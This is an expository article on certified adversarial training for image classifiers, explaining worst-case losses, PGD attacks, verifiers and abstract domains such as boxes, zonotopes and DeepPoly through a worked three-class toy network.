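# Certified adversarial training with abstract interpretation: the worst-case over-approximated output as a training loss

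## Adversarial perturbations and the worst-case loss

Certified adversarial training is a family of methods for training a neural network so that one can prove, for many inputs, that no small change to the input alters the network's prediction. Each training step computes a set that contains every output the network could give as the input varies within a fixed range, and training lowers the highest loss over that set. One way to compute such a set is abstract interpretation, a technique originally developed for proving facts about programs. Most of the experiments use small image classifiers.

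An image classifier takes a list of pixel values, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and returns a raw score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. Suppose a network for handwritten digits gives 4.0 to "eight", 2.5 to "two" and less to the other digits, so it predicts "eight". If that is correct, the margin of "two" (its logit minus the correct class's logit) is −1.5. The prediction stays correct as long as the margin of every wrong class is negative. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, typically the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class.

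A network can perform well on test images and still misclassify images almost identical to them. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used an optimiser to search for tiny changes that would make a network misclassify an image, and found them for every network they studied. They named the altered images adversarial examples. Random noise is far less harmful. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes with roughly a sixteenth of that standard deviation left none. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) refers to a decade of attacks, defences and attempted explanations since then.

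*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave an early explanation using a linear score $w^\top x$ over $n$ pixels, where an attacker may move each pixel by at most ε. The most damaging change moves each pixel $i$ by ε in the direction of the sign of $w_i$, which raises the score by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. If the weights have average magnitude $m$, this equals $\epsilon m n$, so the damage grows with the number of pixels even though each pixel still moves by at most ε. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. For a linear model that told threes from sevens with 1.6% error, the worst-case change at ε = 0.25 raised the error to 99%. The worst case has an exact formula for a linear model, but the non-linear layers of a deep network make it harder to compute.

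The same work gives a reason for limiting the change to each pixel separately. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, and a classifier has no good reason to react to differences below that precision. The limit defines the perturbation region, the set of inputs that an attacker may substitute for $x$:

$$B_\epsilon(x) = \{x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every coordinate } i\}.$$

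Geometrically, this set is a box with sides of length 2ε around the image, called an $\ell_\infty$ ball. It crudely approximates the set of images that look the same to a person. For example, a slightly rotated picture usually lies outside the box, so a proof about the box does not cover it.

### The min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the goal of robust training as a single optimisation problem, following a tradition in robust optimisation that they trace to the statistician Abraham Wald:

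$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} L(f_\theta(x'), y) \Big].$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights θ, $y$ is the correct label and $L$ is the loss. The inner maximum is the worst-case loss, the highest loss the network actually incurs anywhere in the region around $x$. The outer minimisation chooses weights that make this loss small on average over the data, which in practice means over the training images.

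A small enough worst-case loss guarantees that no allowed perturbation can change the prediction. With cross-entropy, if the worst-case loss for an image is below log 2 (about 0.69), the correct class has a probability above one half at every point of the region. However, this guarantee requires computing the maximum loss over the region.

Most of the networks in question use ReLUs, units that compute $\max(0, v)$. A ReLU is on when its input is positive, passing the value through, and off when its input is negative, returning zero. For a fixed pattern of on and off ReLUs, the network is a linear function, and a linear-programming solver can find the worst margin quickly. But the pattern can change within the region, and $n$ ReLUs allow up to $2^n$ patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. They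 built small groups of ReLUs that compute the logical operations "or", "not" and "and". With these groups, any formula of the standard satisfiability problem 3-SAT can be turned into a network whose output can reach a given range exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, which few computer scientists expect to be possible.

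Later work strengthened this result. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the problem is hard even for one-layer networks with simple specifications, and its extended version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), supplies a bound missing from the original argument for membership in NP. Approximation does not obviously make the problem easier. According to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the smallest adversarial change within a factor of about $\ln n$ for a network of $n$ neurons. That theorem applies to changes measured by their sum over all pixels, so it does not directly cover the box used here.

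These results all concern the hardest networks. Particular networks may still be easy to verify, and training could steer towards them, a possibility that certified training exploits. But training needs the inner maximum for every image in every batch, and an exact solver is far too slow for that, even when it eventually succeeds.

What remains is to replace the maximum with something cheaper, and the replacement can err on either side. The loss at any single point of the region is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so an attack that finds a bad point $x_{\text{adv}}$ gives an attack-based loss. Alternatively, an analysis can compute a set of outputs that is sound, meaning that it leaves out nothing the network can produce on the region. The loss at the worst point of that set is an upper bound, the bound-based loss:

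$$L(f_\theta(x_{\text{adv}}), y) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} L(f_\theta(x'), y) \;\le\; L_{\text{bound}}.$$

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at a random point of the region, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and moves every pixel by a fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss. It then clips any pixel that has left the region back to the edge, and repeats. With step size $s$ and $\Pi$ for the clipping, one step is

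$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + s \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t), y))\big).$$

(The "descent" in the name is on the negative of the loss.) To train on MNIST at ε = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues ran 40 such steps of size 0.01, then updated the weights on the perturbed images instead of the originals.

How close PGD comes to the true maximum has to be tested by experiment. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This is fair evidence that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better, but they acknowledged that it cannot exclude isolated points with a much higher loss. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) reports such a case. On a small network at ε = 0.1, PGD with 200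 steps and 10 restarts failed to change the prediction for an image of an eight, but an exhaustive search of the same region found a version that the network classified as a two.

### Verifiers, accuracies and benchmarks

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that every margin stays negative over the whole region. A complete verifier decides every case if it has enough time. Reluplex, an early complete verifier, extends a linear-programming algorithm to handle ReLUs and splits a problem into "on" and "off" cases only where it must. Katz and colleagues developed it and used it to prove properties of prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Other complete verifiers encode the on/off choices as integer variables and pass the problem to a commercial solver.

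An incomplete verifier computes only a sound upper bound on each margin. If all the bounds are negative, the network is robust on that region. If any bound is positive, the result is inconclusive because the network may be vulnerable or the bound may be loose. Incomplete verifiers are much faster than complete ones, and several are fast enough to run inside a training loop. Current complete verifiers are built around them. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes their branch-and-bound search, which splits any problem the incomplete verifier cannot settle into smaller ones and bounds each in turn. Hard cases can still exceed any reasonable limit on computation.

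The literature reports three accuracies:

- Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. Papers also call it natural or standard accuracy.
- Adversarial accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a given set of attacks.
- Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves the correct class over the whole perturbation region.

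The share of images on which the network is robust lies between its certified and adversarial accuracy, and both of these depend on the tools used to measure them. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had an adversarial accuracy of 93.2% against one run of PGD with 40 steps, but 89.3% against 100 steps and 20 restarts. By contrast, a better verifier or a longer time limit can only raise certified accuracy. Gowal and colleagues gave an integer-programming solver ten minutes per image. If it failed, they tried a looser linear relaxation, and if that failed too, they counted the image as attackable, so their error rates may overstate the real ones.

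Adversarial accuracy can be far higher than certified accuracy. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) trained a network with PGD that had 98.97% adversarial accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.1, yet their verifier could not certify any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each. The network may well be robust on nearly all of those images, even though nobody can prove it in a reasonable time.

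Most papers on certified training test on the same five settings. Two use MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28 grey digits, at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. Two use CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, at ε = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, which are two and eight steps of an 8-bit colour value. The fifth uses TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, at ε = 1/255. The MNIST radii are much larger than the others, but the digits are close to pure black and white and stay legible under changes of that size. The radius still needs a limit, because at any ε above 0.5 an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could tell them apart.

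### From program analysis to a training loss

Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation in 1977 as a way to analyse programs without running them on every input. The analyser follows a description of a whole set of values, such as an interval, through the program instead of a single value. After each operation, the description includes every value that could result, and usually some that could not.

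A neural network is a program made of a few kinds of arithmetic step, so abstract interpretation can be applied to it too. In 2018, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues did this for already trained networks in *AI2*. Their analyser pushes a simple shape containing the perturbation region through the layers and checks the classes on the resulting shape. It could prove useful robustness properties for convolutional networks with 53,000 neurons, and on networks with 1,200 neurons or more it took minutes where Reluplex took hours. They also compared networks trained with different defences against attack, and found that the analyser could prove much more about some than others. None of those defences had aimed at provability, so there was reason to think that training for it directly would achieve more.

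Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, had already begun to do that in another way. They wanted proofs because new attacks had broken many unproven defences within months. They enclosed the set of logits reachable from the region in a larger convex set, which turns the search for the worst margin into a linear program. Solving that program for each image would be too slow, but any feasible solution of its dual gives a valid bound, and one backward pass through a slightly modified network finds such a solution. They trained on the worst-case loss over the convex set. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the resulting network had a proven error below 5.8% against every attack within the region. A concurrent method, based on semidefinite programming and limited to two-layer networks, guaranteed an error of at most 35%.

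In *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018) brought abstract interpretation into training. The analyser in their system, DiffAI, is differentiable from end to end, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to improve the bounds. They offered several ways to pass shapes through a layer, some faster and some more precise.

Later that year Gowal and colleagues introduced interval bound propagation (IBP), which uses only the crudest shape, a box that records one lower and one upper bound for each neuron. It takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. On an arbitrary network its bounds are often too loose to prove anything, but training with a suitable loss and a slowly growing perturbation radius produced networks on which the bounds were tight. The certified error (the share of test images without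 a proof) fell from the previous best of 3.67% to 2.23% on MNIST at ε = 0.1, from 19.32% to 8.05% at ε = 0.3, and from 78.22% to 67.96% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Many had expected better results from tighter bounds that take more computation. Eight years later the best methods still rely on interval bounds, which Kaulen and colleagues also find surprising given how loose those bounds are.

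## How an abstract interpreter bounds a network's outputs

DiffAI and interval bound propagation both pass a shape through the network, using a rule at each layer to turn the shape of possible inputs into a shape of possible outputs. Updating the shape must take little compute, and each output shape must include every value the layer could produce from its input shape.

### Sound rules and their composition

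An abstract domain is a family of simple shapes, such as boxes, each described by a list of numbers. Two functions connect these descriptions to sets of points. Concretization (γ) maps a description $d$ to the set of points it represents. Abstraction (α) maps a set $X$ to a description that covers it, so that $X \subseteq \gamma(\alpha(X))$. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the points (0, 1) and (3, −9). The smallest box around them has a first coordinate in [0, 3] and a second in [−9, 1], so it also contains points outside the original set, such as (1, 0). Abstracting the perturbation region loses nothing, because the region is already a box and remains one if the analyser clips pixel values to the valid brightness range.

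An abstract transformer $f^\#$ for a layer $f$ takes one description to another. It is sound if, for every description $d$,

$$f(\gamma(d)) \subseteq \gamma(f^\#(d)).$$

In words, running the real layer on any point of the old shape gives a point of the new shape.

Suppose that $f^\#$ is sound for one layer and $g^\#$ is sound for the next. Then

$$g(f(\gamma(d))) \;\subseteq\; g(\gamma(f^\#(d))) \;\subseteq\; \gamma(g^\#(f^\#(d))).$$

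The first inclusion holds because $f(\gamma(d))$ lies inside $\gamma(f^\#(d))$, and applying $g$ to a larger set can only add outputs. The second holds because $g^\#$ is sound for the description $f^\#(d)$. So applying the two rules in turn is sound for the two layers together, and repeating the argument covers any number of layers. Someone building an analyser therefore has to check only one rule for each kind of operation, however deep the network is. If the analysis starts from $\alpha(B_\epsilon(x))$, the final shape contains every logit vector that the network can produce on the perturbation region.

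Tightness does not carry over in this way. Singh and colleagues point out that a chain of rules can be loose even when each rule gives the tightest result its domain allows for its own layer. The network worked through below is an example.

The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) describes a verifier that rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the true value always stays between them. This mode runs only on CPUs, not GPUs, and users can switch it off for speed. Rounding errors hardly matter in a training loss, but a proof that ignores them holds only for a version of the network computed with exact arithmetic.

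### Boxes

A box stores a centre $c_i$ and a radius $r_i \ge 0$ for each neuron and stands for all values within $r_i$ of $c_i$. For a linear layer $Wv + b$ (fully connected and convolutional layers both have this form) the rule is

$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ replaces every weight by its absolute value. Output $i$ moves furthest from its centre when every input $j$ moves by its full radius in the direction of the sign of $W_{ij}$, which is the same worst case as for the linear score in the previous section. The interval for each output is therefore exact, given the box that came in.

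ReLU never decreases, so its smallest output comes from its smallest input and its largest from its largest. The rule applies it to both ends of the interval:

$$[l, u] \;\mapsto\; [\max(0, l),\ \max(0, u)].$$

The analyser then converts the result back to a centre and a radius. It handles other non-decreasing activations, such as the sigmoid, in the same way.

The following network is small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden units and three classes, with A as the correct class:

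$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),$$

$$A = h_1 + h_2, \qquad B = h_1 - h_2 + 0.5, \qquad C = 1.25.$$

For the input (1, 0), both hidden units equal 1 and the logits for A, B and C are 2, 0.5 and 1.25, so the network classifies it correctly. If each input can vary by up to ε = 0.25, the possible inputs form a box with centre (1, 0) and radius (0.25, 0.25). In the first layer, $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ both have centre 1 and radius 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, which gives the interval [0.5, 1.5]. ReLU leaves a positive interval unchanged, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both in [0.5, 1.5]. After the last layer, A is in [1, 3], B is in [−0.5, 1.5], and C stays at 1.25.

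These intervals are too wide. A can reach 3 only if both hidden units equal 1.5, but $h_1 = 1.5$ requires $x_2 = 0.25$ and $h_2 = 1.5$ requires $x_2 = -0.25$. Both ReLUs are active throughout the region, so the network computes $A = 2x_1$ and $B = 2x_2 + 0.5$ there, and the true ranges are [1.5, 2.5] and [0, 1]. Each rule was tight for its own layer. The whole gap comes from treating $h_1$ and $h_2$ as if they could vary independently, when they share both inputs.

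The weight matrices show the size of the gap. Write $W_1$ for the first layer and $W_2$ for the rows of the last layer that give A and B. With every ReLU on, the true radius of the output is $|W_2 W_1|\,r$, but the box rules give $|W_2|\,|W_1|\,r$:

$$|W_2 W_1| = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad |W_2|\,|W_1| = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the true product, the two paths from $x_2$ to A have opposite signs and cancel, as do the two paths from $x_1$ to B. Taking absolute values layer by layer removes the signs before the paths can cancel. Boxes are therefore loose where a network relies on cancellation between paths, but they are exact where no paths cancel and every ReLU stays on.

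Lemesle and colleagues give the simplest example of this over-approximation. If $x$ lies in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic puts $x - x$ in [−2, 2], although the answer is always zero. Each layer of a deep network multiplies the excess. Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2019) warn in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* that in networks as deep as ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, the imprecision can grow exponentially and cause numerical overflow before the analysis reaches the loss.

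### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes several neurons with a common set of error terms. Each neuron has a centre and a list of coefficients,

$$v_i = c_i + \sum_{j=1}^{m} G_{ij}\, e_j, \qquad e_j \in [-1, 1],$$

and an error term $e_j$ takes the same value wherever it appears. Two neurons that depend on the same pixel therefore move together. Geometrically, a zonotope is a convex shape with flat faces that is symmetric about its centre. A box is the special case in which every neuron has one error term of its own.

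Linear layers cause no loss. Substituting the formula for $v$ into $Wv + b$ gives

$$W(c + Ge) + b = (Wc + b) + (WG)\,e,$$

which is again a zonotope, with centre $Wc + b$ and coefficients $WG$. The equality holds for every value of the error terms, so the new shape contains exactly the outputs that the layer produces on the old one. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, rely on the same property, and add that the rule also preserves each point's dependence on the original error terms. The analyser takes absolute values only when it needs an interval for a neuron, and then the interval is $c_i \pm \sum_j |G_{ij}|$.

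In the example, the inputs are $x_1 = 1 + 0.25e_1$ and $x_2 = 0.25e_2$. The first layer gives

$$x_1 + x_2 = 1 + 0.25e_1 + 0.25e_2, \qquad x_1 - x_2 = 1 + 0.25e_1 - 0.25e_2.$$

Both expressions lie in [0.5, 1.5], as before, so both ReLUs are on and pass their input through unchanged. The last layer adds and subtracts them:

$$A = 2 + 0.5e_1 \in [1.5, 2.5], \qquad B = 0.5 + 0.5e_2 \in [0, 1].$$

These ranges are exact. They also determine the classification, because A is always at least 1.5 and both B and C are always below that. The box's lower bound of 1 for A does not rule out C scoring higher.

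Program analysts had other domains that relate variables to one another, such as octagons, which bound the sums and differences of pairs of variables. According to Singh and colleagues, these have not proved useful for neural networks, because on linear layers they require more computation than boxes and are no more precise.

### Hybrid zonotopes

Keeping a shared error term for every pixel is expensive, and a hybrid zonotope lets the analyser choose which ones to keep. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, a 2021 paper, describes it as the sum of a zonotope and a box. Each neuron has a centre, coefficients for the shared error terms, and one further radius for an error that belongs to that neuron alone:

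$$v_i = c_i + r_i\, \beta_i + \sum_{j=1}^{m} G_{ij}\, e_j, \qquad \beta_i, e_j \in [-1, 1].$$

DiffAI uses this domain, which Goubault and Putot introduced in 2008. A linear layer maps the centre $c$ to $Wc + b$, the shared coefficients $G$ to $WG$, and the private radii $r$ to $|W|r$. With no shared terms, this rule is interval bound propagation.

On the example network, suppose the analyser keeps a shared term for $x_1$ and stores the variation of $x_2$ as a private radius. After the first layer, both hidden units are $1 + 0.25e_1$ with a private radius of 0.25. In B the shared terms cancel and the two radii add to 0.5, so the bound is the exact range, [0, 1]. In A nothing cancels, and the bound is [1, 3], as with boxes. Sharing $x_2$ instead makes A exact and leaves B as loose as with boxes. The precision gained from a given number of shared terms therefore depends on which inputs get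 them.

Mirman and colleagues implemented this choice as extra layers that change only the analysis. A correlation layer converts the private radii of selected neurons into shared terms. This leaves the set of points unchanged but lets errors that were separate cancel in later layers. A decorrelation layer adds the absolute values of some shared coefficients to the private radius, which reduces computation but loses the correlations those terms tracked. They proposed several ways to select neurons, such as taking the $k$ neurons with the largest upper bounds, and used the method to train a 34-layer residual network.

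Lemesle and colleagues also use the name "hybrid zonotope", but for a different object, in which some error terms take only the values −1 and 1 and the terms must satisfy equality constraints. It can represent a ReLU network exactly, but computing a bound from it requires an integer-programming solver, so for now it works only on small networks.

### ReLUs that may be on or off

At ε = 0.25, the example network is affine over the input region. If ε grows to 0.75, both $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ range over [−0.5, 2.5], so each hidden unit may be on or off. A ReLU is unstable if its input interval contains values on both sides of zero. Its graph then has a corner inside the interval, which a zonotope cannot represent exactly, so the rule encloses the graph in a simpler shape.

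The usual enclosure is a band between two parallel lines. For an input $x$ in $[l, u]$ with $l < 0 < u$, choose a slope λ between 0 and 1. The difference between $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\lambda x$ is zero at the corner and largest at one of the ends, where it equals $-\lambda l$ or $(1-\lambda)u$. With $k$ for the larger of these two numbers,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \in \lambda x + [0, k].$$

The term $\lambda x$ keeps the input's shared error terms, scaled by λ, and the interval $[0, k]$ becomes a new error term. The rule is sound for every slope λ, but the slope determines how much of the output's dependence on the input the rule preserves.

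Mirman and colleagues gave DiffAI four rules for this case.

- zBox uses λ = 0. The output interval is $[0, u]$, here [0, 2.5], which is as tight as an interval for this unit can be. But the output no longer has any link to the input.
- zDiag uses λ = 1. It adds an error in $[0, -l]$ to the input, here $x + [0, 0.5]$, so the output ranges over [−0.5, 3]. That interval is worse at both ends, and it includes negative values that no ReLU can return. In exchange, every shared error term passes through at full strength.
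- zSwitch picks one of these for each unit. It uses zBox if the interval reaches further below zero than above, and zDiag otherwise. Here 2.5 is greater than 0.5, so it uses zDiag.
- zSmooth averages the two, with weight $u/(u-l)$ on zDiag and the rest on zBox. Here the weights are 5/6 and 1/6, and the output ranges over about [−0.42, 2.92].

In DiffAI the new error goes into the private radius, so the number of shared terms does not grow with depth.

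The wider interval can still be the better choice. With zBox, the example's hidden units are both in [0, 2.5] and independent, so A is in [0, 5]. With zDiag they are

$$h_1 = 1.25 + 0.75e_1 + 0.75e_2 + 0.25\beta_1, \qquad h_2 = 1.25 + 0.75e_1 - 0.75e_2 + 0.25\beta_2.$$

The terms in $e_2$ cancel in the sum, which leaves A in [0.5, 4.5]. The zDiag interval for each hidden unit is wider than the zBox interval by 1, but its interval for A is narrower by 1. If the next layer used only $h_1$, zBox would give the tighter bound.

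The rules can be compared by the area of the band over the input interval, $k(u - l)$, which here is 7.5 for zBox and 1.5 for zDiag. In general the two areas are $u(u-l)$ and $-l(u-l)$, so zSwitch always picks the smaller. Its drawback for training is that a small change in the network's weights can move the centre of the interval across zero, which abruptly replaces one rule with the other. zSmooth instead changes the weights it gives the two rules gradually, but the area of its band (here 2.5) is at least as large as zSwitch's.

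In the same year Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, worked out the slope with the smallest area of all. The area shrinks as λ rises from 0, until the errors at the two ends are equal, and then grows again. The minimum is at

$$\lambda = \frac{u}{u-l}, \qquad k = \frac{-ul}{u-l}.$$

In the example, λ = 5/6, k is about 0.42, and the area is 1.25. The slope is the same as in zSmooth, but the band is half as high. The DeepZ verifier uses this rule and adds one new shared error term for each unstable ReLU, so the new errors can also cancel in later layers. The earlier AI2 analyser also used zonotopes, but its general-purpose ReLU rule was slower and less precise.

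Choosing the smallest area is only a heuristic. The intersection of two zonotopes is usually not a zonotope, so the advantages of two rules cannot be combined in one shape. Singh and colleagues explain that this is why no rule for an unstable ReLU is best in every case. A zonotope's bound can even be no tighter than a box's. Athavale and colleagues analyze a network with the same first layer as the example and the output $h_1 + h_2$, on inputs between 0 and 1. There $x_1 - x_2$ ranges over [−1, 1], and one unstable ReLU loosens the zonotope's bound on the output to [0, 3]. Boxes give the same bound, while the true range is [0, 2]. Because the box rule is tighter for a ReLU considered alone, PyRAT always runs boxes alongside its other domains and intersects the resulting intervals.

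### Linear bounds

DeepPoly and CROWN are two closely related analyses that store inequalities instead of error terms. In DeepPoly, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, introduced, each neuron has one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound in terms of earlier neurons, plus an ordinary interval. For an unstable ReLU the upper bound is the straight line from $(l, 0)$ to $(u, u)$, and the lower bound is either 0 or $x$, whichever encloses the smaller area. To bound a later neuron, the analysis substitutes the bounds of the layer before, then those of the layer before that, until only the inputs remain. For A in the example at ε = 0.75, the upper bounds give

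$$A = h_1 + h_2 \;\le\; \tfrac{5}{6}(x_1 + x_2 + 0.5) + \tfrac{5}{6}(x_1 - x_2 + 0.5) \;=\; \tfrac{5}{6}(2x_1 + 1) \;\le\; 3.75,$$

where $x_2$ has cancelled before any interval came in. Keeping both lower bounds, 0 and $x$, would describe the ReLU more tightly. But each substitution would then multiply the number of inequalities, and a neuron with $p$ positive weights could end up with $2^p$ lower bounds.

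The table compares the output bounds at ε = 0.75, rounded to two decimals. For zSwitch they are the same as for zDiag.

| Rule for the ReLUs | Each hidden unit | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True range | [0, 2.5] | [0.5, 3.5] | [−1, 2] |
| zBox (same as plain boxes here) | [0, 2.5] | [0, 5] | [−2, 3] |
| zDiag | [−0.5, 3] | [0.5, 4.5] | [−1.5, 2.5] |
| zSmooth | [−0.42, 2.92] | [0.42, 4.58] | [−1.58, 2.58] |
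| DeepZ | [−0.42, 2.5] | [0.42, 3.75] | [−1.17, 2.17] |
| DeepPoly | [−0.5, 2.5] | [0.5, 3.75] | [−1.25, 2.25] |

DeepPoly is tighter than DeepZ for A and looser for B. In general neither domain contains the other, though Singh and colleagues report that DeepPoly is often more precise in practice. The strongest verifiers build on bounds of this kind. α,β-CROWN, which combines the CROWN domain with branch and bound, won the annual competition for neural network verifiers every year from 2021 to 2024.

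PyRAT can make a zonotope fit each unstable ReLU more closely by attaching linear constraints to its error terms, such as "the output is at least zero" and "the output is at least the input". Computing an interval from the constrained zonotope then requires solving an optimisation problem. Lemesle and colleagues solve it approximately by gradient ascent on the dual problem, and they can stop at any time because every feasible dual value is a valid bound.

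### What the domains cost

The amount of computation matters more in training than in verification, because training repeats the analysis for every image in every epoch. With boxes, each linear layer requires one product with $W$ and one with $|W|$, so the analysis takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes, regardless of how many pixels may vary.

Each error term in a zonotope goes through the linear layers as an extra column, so a zonotope with $m$ error terms takes about $m + 1$ passes. A full zonotope starts with 784 terms for an MNIST digit, one for each pixel, and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. The DeepZ rule adds another term for each unstable ReLU. PyRAT can merge error terms to keep their number under a limit, but this loses some precision. A hybrid zonotope with $m$ shared terms takes about $m + 2$ passes, and the user can set $m$ in advance because DiffAI's ReLU rules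 add no shared terms.

The slowest step in DeepPoly is substituting back to the inputs. With $L$ layers of at most $n$ neurons, this takes on the order of $n^2 L$ operations for a single neuron, about as many as the box analysis needs for the entire network. Stopping the substitution after a few layers saves time but gives looser bounds.

An abstract domain can be fast enough for verification but too slow for training. On an MNIST network with 88,500 hidden units at ε = 0.1, DeepZ took an average of 133 seconds per image and proved 97% of the cases it tried. That is practical for checking the hundred test images its developers used, but a single pass through 60,000 training images would take about three months at the same speed. Graphics processors and fewer error terms can greatly reduce this time. Boxes still take far less computation than any domain that tracks dependencies, and the extra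 precision of those domains does not always produce a better network.

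## The margin loss computed on the over-approximated output

The analysis ends with a shape that contains every logit vector the network can produce on the perturbation region. Gradient descent needs a single number to lower, so training has to reduce that shape to a number. For a logit vector $z$ and a correct class $y$, the margin loss is the largest margin of any incorrect class:

$$m(z, y) = \max_{i \ne y}\,(z_i - z_y).$$

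The margin loss is negative when the correct class has the highest logit, positive when another class has a higher one, and zero when the correct class ties for the highest. On the unperturbed input (1, 0), the example network from the previous section gives A, B and C the logits 2, 0.5 and 1.25. The margins of B and C are then −1.5 and −0.75, so the margin loss is −0.75, the margin of C, whose logit is closest to A's.

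De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, and Kaulen and colleagues define the margin with the opposite sign, so a lower bound in their notation is the negative of an upper bound here.

### What a negative value proves

Let $S$ be the final shape. Since it leaves out no real output, its highest margin loss cannot be below the true worst case:

$$\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} m(f_\theta(x'), y) \;\le\; \max_{z \in S} m(z, y).$$

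If the right-hand side is negative, every incorrect class has a negative margin at every point of the region, so no allowed perturbation can change the prediction. This proof covers only this one input, but it holds for any weights, including those of an untrained or partly trained network. Training on the bound only makes a negative value more likely.

A positive value is inconclusive because it can occur whether or not an attack exists. In the example network at ε = 0.75, the attacker can move the input to (0.25, 0), where both hidden units equal 0.25 and A falls to 0.5, below C at 1.25. Any sound bound must therefore be positive at this ε. At ε = 0.25 no attack exists, but the box bound is still positive, as the calculation below shows.

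How often a positive value is a false alarm depends on the network. Gowal and colleagues measured this for networks trained on box bounds by checking the same test images with the bounds alone and then with their integer-programming solver. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the bounds failed to verify 68.44% of the images and the solver failed on 67.96%, so false alarms were rare. At ε = 2/255, the figures were 55.88% and 49.98%, so about one in ten of the bounds' failures was a false alarm. The true fraction may be higher because the solver timed out on some images.

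If the margin loss computed on the over-approximated output is negative for every training image, no attacker who changes each pixel by at most ε can cause an error on any of those images. Training lowers the average loss, which can be negative even when the loss on some images is positive, so this guarantee requires checking each image separately.

A test image is usually outside all of the boxes around the training images, so the proof doesn't cover it. Even if it were within ε of a training image in every pixel, and so proved to get that image's label, its own perturbation region would extend beyond the proved box. Certifying each new image therefore requires a separate run of the analysis. Certified accuracy on a test set is only an estimate of certified accuracy on new images, and it applies only if they come from the same source. With 10,000 test images and a certified error near 2%,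 the sampling error of that estimate is about 0.15 percentage points.

There is some evidence that proofs at a given radius carry over imperfectly to unseen images. Gowal and colleagues found that networks generalised better when trained with a larger radius than the one used in the test. Their lowest certified error on MNIST at ε = 0.1 came from training at 0.2, and at ε = 0.3 from training at 0.4. Kaulen and colleagues likewise treat the training radius as a setting to tune separately.

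In deployment the correct class is unknown, but the analysis can still run with the predicted class in place of $y$. A negative value then proves that the prediction is the same everywhere in the region, though not that it is correct.

### One upper bound for each incorrect class

The margin loss on a shape is a maximum over points of a maximum over classes, and the two can change places:

$$\max_{z \in S}\, \max_{i \ne y}\,(z_i - z_y) \;=\; \max_{i \ne y}\, \max_{z \in S}\,(z_i - z_y).$$

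The analyser therefore computes one upper bound for each incorrect class and takes the largest, which adds no further over-approximation. With ten classes, it computes nine bounds.

With boxes, the obvious bound for a class is the upper end of its logit's interval minus the lower end of the correct class's interval. In the example at ε = 0.25, the interval for the correct class, A, is [1, 3], the interval for B is [−0.5, 1.5], and the logit for C is always 1.25. The bounds are 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 for B and 1.25 − 1 = 0.25 for C.

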